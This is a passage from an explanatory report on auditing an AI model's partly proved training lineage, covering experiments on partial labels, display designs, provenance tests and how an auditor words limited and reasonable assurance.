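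Two other gaps in the record are more suspicious because they would be easy to fill. Company A declined to say whether it ran any unlisted stages, but secrecy could explain that too. Company B has not proved that c_in commits to the file with hash h₃, though doing so would have added less than 2 percent to the work of producing its fine-tuning proof.

Photographs and videos often lose their credentials for innocent reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. It treats a credential as evidence of provenance but draws no conclusion from a missing one.

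Buyers may not hold a developer's silence against it, even when they should. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the economic argument in a simple game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the argument predicts for those with something to hide. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Buyers of AI models rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what happened in pretraining. A developer can therefore profit from selective proving even when a careful buyer would see through it.

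### Experiments with partly labelled news and images

Several experiments have tested how marks on some items change people's view of the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known ones. In its first study, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032 and raised that of headlines without a warning, whether true or false, by 0.011. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, about a fifth said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

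If the side effect of warnings were a third as large as their direct effect, warnings would increase average belief in false headlines when fact-checkers marked fewer than a quarter of them. Pennycook and colleagues put this threshold at a third of false headlines.

Their second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more obvious "FALSE" stamp. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a stamp, the figure for the unstamped false ones was 36.2 percent. It fell to 26.9 percent in a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. The "TRUE" stamps made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

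Later studies of AI-generated images found weaker or less consistent effects. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real and six AI-generated images and labelled three of the AI-generated ones. Labelling caused belief that the pictured events had happened to fall by about 0.09 for labelled images and rise by 0.019 for unlabelled ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase was clearest for real images, where it did no harm, and was not statistically significant for the unlabelled AI-generated ones.

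*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labelling only some content also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect. It is probably real but small, and seems to depend on how prominent the labels are.

Incomplete records can also lead people to trust too little. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a copy of a Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated each item on a five-point scale, then rated it again after seeing the feed with provenance records. The records helped people spot deceptive composites, whose trust ratings fell by about 0.7 points.

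About half the participants saw some records marked "incomplete", meaning that somebody had edited the file with a tool that did not update the record, or "invalid", meaning that somebody had tampered with the record. Marking a genuine news article's record as incomplete lowered trust in the article by 0.48 points compared with the same article without the mark. Marking another genuine article's record as invalid lowered trust by 1.13 points. Undamaged records also gained slightly, by 0.08 points, from appearing beside flawed ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the content. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source".

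### How far these results apply to training records

These experiments all concerned news posts, headlines, images or videos. Most participants were members of the public who looked at each item briefly and had nothing to lose by being wrong. A hospital choosing a model has weeks to decide, with help from a lawyer and perhaps an engineer. The stages of a lineage also depend on one another, unlike headlines in a feed. We therefore can't assume the effects would be the same size for training records, though people reading them seem likely to make the same mistakes.

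The marks in most of these experiments were also warnings or neutral descriptions, while "proved" is praise. When Pennycook and colleagues added praise for some headlines, people became more careful about the unmarked ones. A reader who sees all four stages may likewise become more wary of the three without a proof. Applying a word such as "proved" to the whole model without showing the stages seems more dangerous.

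The implied truth effect is a closer match for records that carry warnings. In the example, a verifier of company A's continued pretraining would attach a warning about extracted chip keys. Company A's pretraining would have no warning, because nobody has verified anything about it. A hurried reader could conclude that the pretraining is sounder than the continued pretraining.

Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a record's format misleads readers. They could give buyers and auditors the same four-stage record in different formats, then ask which target claims it supports. They should score the answers for accuracy instead of asking how much people trust the model, since the format that inspires the most trust could also be the most misleading.

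### What a partial proof still contributes

Company B's proof still helps narrow the search if something goes wrong. Suppose investigators discover that exactly one stage used data set D. Given the hospital's earlier doubts, the chance that company B's fine-tuning was responsible is under 1 percent, compared with about 55 percent for pretraining. If company B had offered only a developer claim, with the same doubt of 0.10 as company A's, the chance would have been about 36 percent for each of those two stages. Investigators can therefore leave company B until last, and company B has a good defence against a false accusation.

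The proof can also become more useful later. If somebody establishes that the weights in c_in were W₃, the proof will connect to company A's record, and nobody will need to prove the fine-tuning again. Company A could then add better evidence for its own stages, or prove the next round of preference tuning.

Buyers would discourage developers from starting proofs if they gave no credit for incomplete ones, but would leave developers no reason to continue if they gave full credit for the smallest proof. Buyers can avoid both problems by tying credit to a target claim.

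### Four displays of the same record

Most buyers will see a summary before the nine fields on each stage label. The table compares four ways to summarise the example.

| Display | What it would show for W₄ | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single badge | "Training proved" | Nearly everything, including which stage has the proof |
| Count | "1 of 4 stages proved" | The size of the stage, and whether the list is complete |
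| Per-stage chart | Four blocks, each with its kind of evidence and its share of operations | The junctions, and what each kind of evidence establishes |
| Sentence naming what is not established | "Nobody has independently confirmed how company A pretrained this model" | How much evidence there is for everything else |

Although a badge is the easiest display to read, it is also the hardest to defend, and redesigning it may not help much. Feng and colleagues tested three indicator designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant differences in trust or understanding. Some participants asked for traffic-light colours, but the researchers advise against them for now because people would take a green light as a verdict on the content. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also argues that provenance works best when people can inspect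 and challenge its claims "instead of being reduced to a badge".

A count at least reveals that some stages lack proofs, but it needs the shares of operations beside it.

The per-stage chart labels every stage, so readers don't have to guess what a blank means. This feature removed the implied truth effect in the second headline study. The blocks should be equal in width, with each stage's share of operations printed inside as a percentage. If width showed the share, company B's stage would be a tenth of a millimetre across in a chart one metre wide. The chart also needs visible marks at the junctions, or four blocks in a row will suggest connections that the evidence doesn't support.

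Of the four displays, only the sentence about what is not established directly corrects a false impression. However, somebody has to choose which gap it names, and the developer would prefer a harmless one. The choice should follow from the target claim. If the hospital is asking about patients' consent, the sentence should be about consent rather than the gap in pretraining. The reaction to incomplete records in the study by Feng and colleagues suggests that the sentence should also explain why the gap exists. Otherwise readers may suspect company A of hiding something when nobody has yet built a system that could prove a run of that size.

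The developer may not control what buyers see. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) followed one AI-generated image with content credentials across several platforms. LinkedIn displayed a credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared only after the person posting the image had chosen to disclose that it was AI-generated. A model marketplace could similarly shorten a careful chart to a badge. The sentence is more likely to survive if company B puts it in the first line of the model's description:

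"Company B has proved how it fine-tuned this model, but not which base model it started from. Pretraining made up 94.5 percent of the computation, and the only evidence for how it was done is company A's own account."

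## How an auditor can weigh and report on a partly proved chain

Suppose the hospital hires its own auditor before deploying W₄ and wants opinions on two target claims: that no stage used data set D, and that the last stage trained on safety data set S. S is a published set of dangerous medical requests with safe replies, and company B says it mixed S into the patients' notes.

Demand for outside auditors is growing. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, but that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit.

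The hospital's auditor could work in seven steps:

1. Fix the exact target claim.
2. Mark the stages and junctions it needs.
3. Check that each piece of evidence supports the statement needed from it.
4. List the trust roots that several pieces of evidence share.
5. Look for missing stages.
6. Decide what further evidence would reduce doubt most.
7. State the conclusion with its conditions.

### Fixing the claims and marking what they need

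The claim "no stage used D" is ambiguous. Company A may have used a reward model trained on D, or text generated by another model trained on D. A web page in the pretraining data may quote a few lines of D. The auditor and the hospital should decide which of these count as using D before anyone examines the evidence, or company A could later argue for whichever definition it meets. They might settle on "no update to the weights, from W₀ to the deployed file, used a record from D or a copy that differs only in formatting".

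The other claim could become "the last training run before the deployed file computed updates from every record in version 1.2 of S". This wording leaves out whether the model learned anything from S.

| Part of the lineage | Needed for the claim about D? | Needed for the claim about S? |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights W₀ | Yes | No |
| Company A's three stages | Yes | No |
| Junctions at W₁, W₂ and W₃ | Yes | No |
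| Company B's fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Path from c_out to the deployed file | Yes | Yes |
| No unlisted training | Anywhere in the history | Only after company B's fine-tuning |

### Checking the evidence and its trust roots

Company B's process proof is the main evidence for the claim about S, but it identifies the data only by the commitment c_data. Company B can open c_data at the positions that hold S, which reveals those records and keeps the patients' notes hidden. The auditor then has to read procedure P to check that it trains on S and rewards the safe replies. If the run stopped after four-fifths of the committed data and S was in the last fifth, the proof would pass even though no update used S. A reversed sign in the loss would train the model to avoid the safe replies.

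Company A's record doesn't contain the evidence needed for the claim about D, so the auditor has to ask for it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for audits of things other than past financial accounts. It requires the auditor to request a written statement that the company has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor must then consider whether the statement fits the other evidence and whether the people making it are likely to know the facts. A sales director's signature on a statement about pretraining data would be weak evidence. If company A refuses to sign, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust its other statements and records, including the logs behind the finding on preference tuning.

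To find shared trust roots, the auditor can cross out one at a time and see which evidence is left.

| If this fails | Evidence lost for the claim about D | Evidence lost for the claim about S |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's honesty | Nearly everything about its three stages | None |
| The chip maker's signing keys | The attestation | None |
| Circuit 2.3 | The proof for company B's stage | The proof, which is nearly all the evidence |
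| Company B's honesty | The junction at W₃ and the path to the deployed file | The path to the deployed file |

The claim about S doesn't depend on company A, but almost everything depends on one circuit. The auditor can check the claim without relying on that circuit by repeating company B's whole run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²¹ operations would take one eight-chip machine about a day and a half. The proved procedure uses whole numbers, so the repeat should produce identical weights, but this kind of arithmetic would probably run more slowly. The auditor would need access to W₃ and the patients' notes.

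### Looking for missing stages

Baker and colleagues divide verification of an AI agreement into two tasks. The verifier first confirms that a party's declared computing was as described, then that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. An auditor who examines only the listed stages has completed only the first task.

For the second, the auditor can start with the dates in the record. Company A signed its pretraining statement on 3 February and its attestation on 20 May, 15 weeks later. The continued pretraining would have taken about three days on 2,000 chips. Company A may have spent the rest of that time testing W₁ or waiting for chips, but the auditor should ask to see what the chips were doing.

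Even complete accounts of computing would not settle the claim that no stage used D. Baker and colleagues describe a system meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and a short run on D would be far smaller. They think the system could check a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, such as "no stage used D."

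For the claim about S, the auditor only has to rule out training after company B's proved run. If the auditor repeats the merge of base and adapter and gets exactly the deployed file, no training took place in between.

### Deciding what to check next

The auditor should next run the check that removes the most doubt for the effort. For the claim about D, that is probably the check of the junction at W₃. If company B gave the auditor the base file and the random value r₁, checking them against h₃ and c_in should take days at most. Reducing the doubt about this junction from 0.10 to 0.01 would raise the lower bound on the hospital's confidence from 0.699 to 0.789.

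An independent search of company A's pretraining records might raise the bound by another 0.08. But it could cost as much as an AAL-2 audit, about $1 million, and company A would have to agree to it.

### Logs and partial re-execution

Nobody can now produce a process proof for company A's pretraining, so the auditor has to look for substitutes. Retained logs are the easiest to examine. They may list the files that each step read, and the auditor can compare them with storage records, chip schedules and electricity bills. If company A deposited hashes of its logs with a third party during the run, it could not have rewritten the logs afterwards. It could still have written false entries at the time, so the logs alone cannot prove that the run happened as recorded.

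Partial re-execution can supply some of that evidence if company A kept enough checkpoints. Suppose pretraining took 500,000 steps and company A saved the weights 20 times at equal intervals. To compare a replay with the original run, the auditor has to train from one checkpoint to the next, which takes 25,000 steps or about 4.5×10²³ operations. That is nearly as much computation as all of the continued pretraining, and it covers only 5 percent of the original run.

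A replay also starts from the data and code that company A hands over. These could be designed to fool partial re-execution, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem. A successful replay does not replace evidence about the steps the auditor did not repeat.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspection can often make up for missing technical tools. An inspector could watch company A's next pretraining run, but would learn little about a finished run by visiting today.

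### Testing whether one model descends from another

A model's weights contain some evidence of its ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, and renumbering them doesn't change the model's answers as long as their connections move with them. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 in an unrelated model, but it does resemble unit 17 in a model fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning keeps the numbering.

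The simplest version of the test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then repeats the measurement many times, shuffling the order of one model's units each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, a result that unrelated models would produce only once in a thousand tests. A faster version gives much smaller p-values without shuffling.

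Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The tests still worked on a model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its parent's original training.

A dishonest developer could defeat these tests by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed another test that first matches up the units of the two models. This test also works across different architectures and can show which layers a model inherited. It has no exact error rate, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be for unrelated models, and its results for every related pair were close to zero.

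For the hospital, a test on W₁ and W₄ could show that company B's model is related to company A's base model rather than to someone else's. It could not replace the check on c_in, because W₄ would look related to W₁ whether company B started from W₃, W₂ or a version company A never recorded. The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first.

The test also provides no evidence about D. It treats two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

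These tests need both sets of weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs, so the hospital could run it over the internet. The test sends varied prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and several unrelated models. If the child's outputs match the suspected parent's significantly more often than the closest unrelated model's, the test classifies the child as a descendant of that parent. The result depends on the choice of unrelated models. If none of them was trained on data like W₄'s, a similarity to company A's model that has another cause could look like descent.

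### Testing the final checkpoint

An auditor can also test W₄ for signs of D by comparing its loss on records from D with its loss on similar text first published after training. Because this comparison accounts for how predictable the text is, a much lower loss on D would be a reason to investigate. A normal result would not rule out that company A used D.

Tests of W₄ are the best evidence of how it behaves, but neither target claim covers its behavior. No test can replace a record of how company A made W₄. Even for behavior, Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was at an early stage and that many important properties might remain hard to verify.

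### Combining independent checks

Several imperfect checks can be convincing together if they fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues apply this idea to agreements between countries. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips did | Untrusted suppliers and hackable chips |
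| Network taps | Copies of the data that passes between chips | Nobody has built suitable devices at scale |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with declared work | Matching measurements to computation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who saw a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
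| National intelligence | Information that the other country did not volunteer | Hard for outsiders to verify |

Each layer has to cover every task, from checking declared work to finding hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will choose the task where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection in the weakest task. Baker and colleagues note that this estimate ignores small violations spread over several tasks. It also applies only to deliberate cheating, since honest mistakes can happen in any task.

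An auditor should still check whether the layers share trust roots. The network taps and the analogue sensors would each need a small computing cluster that both sides trust to analyse the data. If they used the same cluster, compromising it could defeat both layers. The two staff-based layers could also fail together if only a few loyal employees knew about the violation.

Company A's auditor could build a smaller version now from logs, staff interviews, power records and a partial replay. The methods that rely on people are the most useful for now, because the technical layers will probably remain easy to circumvent until researchers solve the problems that Baker and colleagues list.

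### Limited and reasonable assurance in one report

The auditor has strong evidence for the claim about S and weak evidence for the claim about D. Accountants can report such a mixture under ISAE 3000, which allows separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, beginning with "in our opinion". For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material error.

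The levels describe the risk that remains after all the auditor's work, so they don't correspond to kinds of evidence. A process proof might support only limited assurance if nobody had reviewed its circuit.

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a sample report that gives reasonable assurance on a company's climate disclosures and limited assurance on its other sustainability disclosures. Each conclusion has its own heading. The report also describes the auditor's procedures for the limited part, because limited assurance can range from just enough to raise readers' confidence meaningfully to just short of reasonable assurance.

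IAASB warns that this extra description can make the limited part look as if it received more work, and suggests that the auditor explain why the description is longer. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that investors who are used to audited accounts may expect the same confidence from sustainability reports. The standard-setter's warnings are not experimental findings, but they are consistent with the experiments on partial labels, in which people read too much into a mark.

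To give limited assurance on the claim about D, an auditor needs enough evidence to make that assurance meaningful under ISAE 3000. An auditor who had seen none of company A's data therefore could not simply report that nothing had come to light, even though that would be true. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

A qualified conclusion holds "except for" the possible effects of a stated gap. If the auditor had good evidence about every stage but preference tuning, it could conclude that no stage used D, except possibly that one. When the possible effects are too widespread for a qualified conclusion, the auditor gives no conclusion, which is called a *disclaimer*. One of IAASB's examples is a company that cannot support its figures for a site that brings in 80 percent of its revenue. A disclaimer fits the claim about D because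 company A's pretraining accounts for 94.5 percent of the model's computation, and the company won't say whether it ran other stages.

### Relying on another auditor

Under ISAE 3000, the hospital's auditor must also judge whether the work behind another auditor's earlier AAL-2 finding on preference tuning is adequate for its own purpose. The earlier auditor compared operation counts with sampled logs. Even if done well, that comparison would not show whether the preference data included D.

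Financial auditors face a similar problem when one firm audits a group of companies and other firms audit its subsidiaries. IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)* (2022) sets the rules for these audits. According to *Group Audits*, a page from SAICA, South Africa's institute of chartered accountants, the revision strengthens the requirements for two-way communication between the auditors. The hospital's auditor should likewise ask the earlier auditor which logs it sampled and whether anything about the data worried it.

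Rules differ on who is responsible for the combined result. According to the auditing website ciferi, ISA 600 does not allow the main auditor to divide responsibility by referring to another firm's work, but the rule for companies listed in the United States does allow it. Sole responsibility gives the main auditor a strong reason to check the earlier work. But readers of a training record also need to know every trust root, including the other auditor. The hospital's auditor can name the earlier firm in the basis for its opinion and still take responsibility for the whole.

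### An overstated opinion and a limited one

An auditor who had seen only company B's proof and the four-stage record might write:

> We have audited the training history of W₄, which has a zero-knowledge proof. In our opinion, none of the model's four training stages used data set D. The last stage trained on safety data set S, so the model is safe for clinical use.

Suppose instead that the auditor followed the seven steps, that company B cooperated fully and that company A did not. A correctly limited opinion could read:

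> The hospital engaged us to report whether any training stage used data set D. We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Company A did not let us examine its pretraining data, and it declined to say whether it ran stages that its record leaves out. Pretraining accounts for 94.5 percent of the declared computation. For safety data set S, we give reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the last training stage behind the file with hash h₄ used every record in version 1.2 of S. We verified company B's process proof, matched S to the committed data, read the training procedure and repeated the merge that produced the file. This opinion assumes that circuit 2.3, its setup and its verifier are sound, and it lapses if anyone finds a relevant fault in them. It does not apply to any other file, and we have no opinion on how the model behaves.

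The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Overstated opinion | Limited opinion | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Covers "the training history of W₄" | Covers two stated claims | A history contains far more facts than anyone checked |
| Says the history has a proof | Says which stage has the proof | The proof covers one stage |
| Says no stage used D | Gives no conclusion | Nobody independent examined the pretraining data |
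| Counts four stages | Mentions possible unlisted stages | Company A would not say whether its list was complete |
| Names the model W₄ | Gives the hash of the deployed file | Company B could deploy another file under the same name |
| Infers that the model is safe | Excludes behaviour | Training on safety data doesn't guarantee safe answers |
| States no assumptions | Names the circuit, setup and verifier | A fault in any of them could make the proof worthless |
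| Has no end | Lapses if someone finds a relevant fault | Evidence can go bad after the auditor signs |

Brundage and colleagues would call the main fault in the overstated version an abstraction error, judging a whole from one part. They also recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to respond to relevant facts that emerge after the report's date, but a reader might never hear about them. If the report states the condition explicitly, the hospital can check for itself whether the opinion still applies.

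The limited opinion puts D first so that a hurried reader doesn't mistake the favorable finding about S for a conclusion about the whole model. Similarly, the IAASB leaves the summary of the auditor's work out of a report that disclaims a conclusion, because readers could take a list of procedures to mean that the auditor did enough to support one.

This can leave out something the hospital would want to know, because the auditor may have established that company B's own fine-tuning did not use D. The auditor can report that finding as a third target claim, under its own heading and with its own level of assurance.
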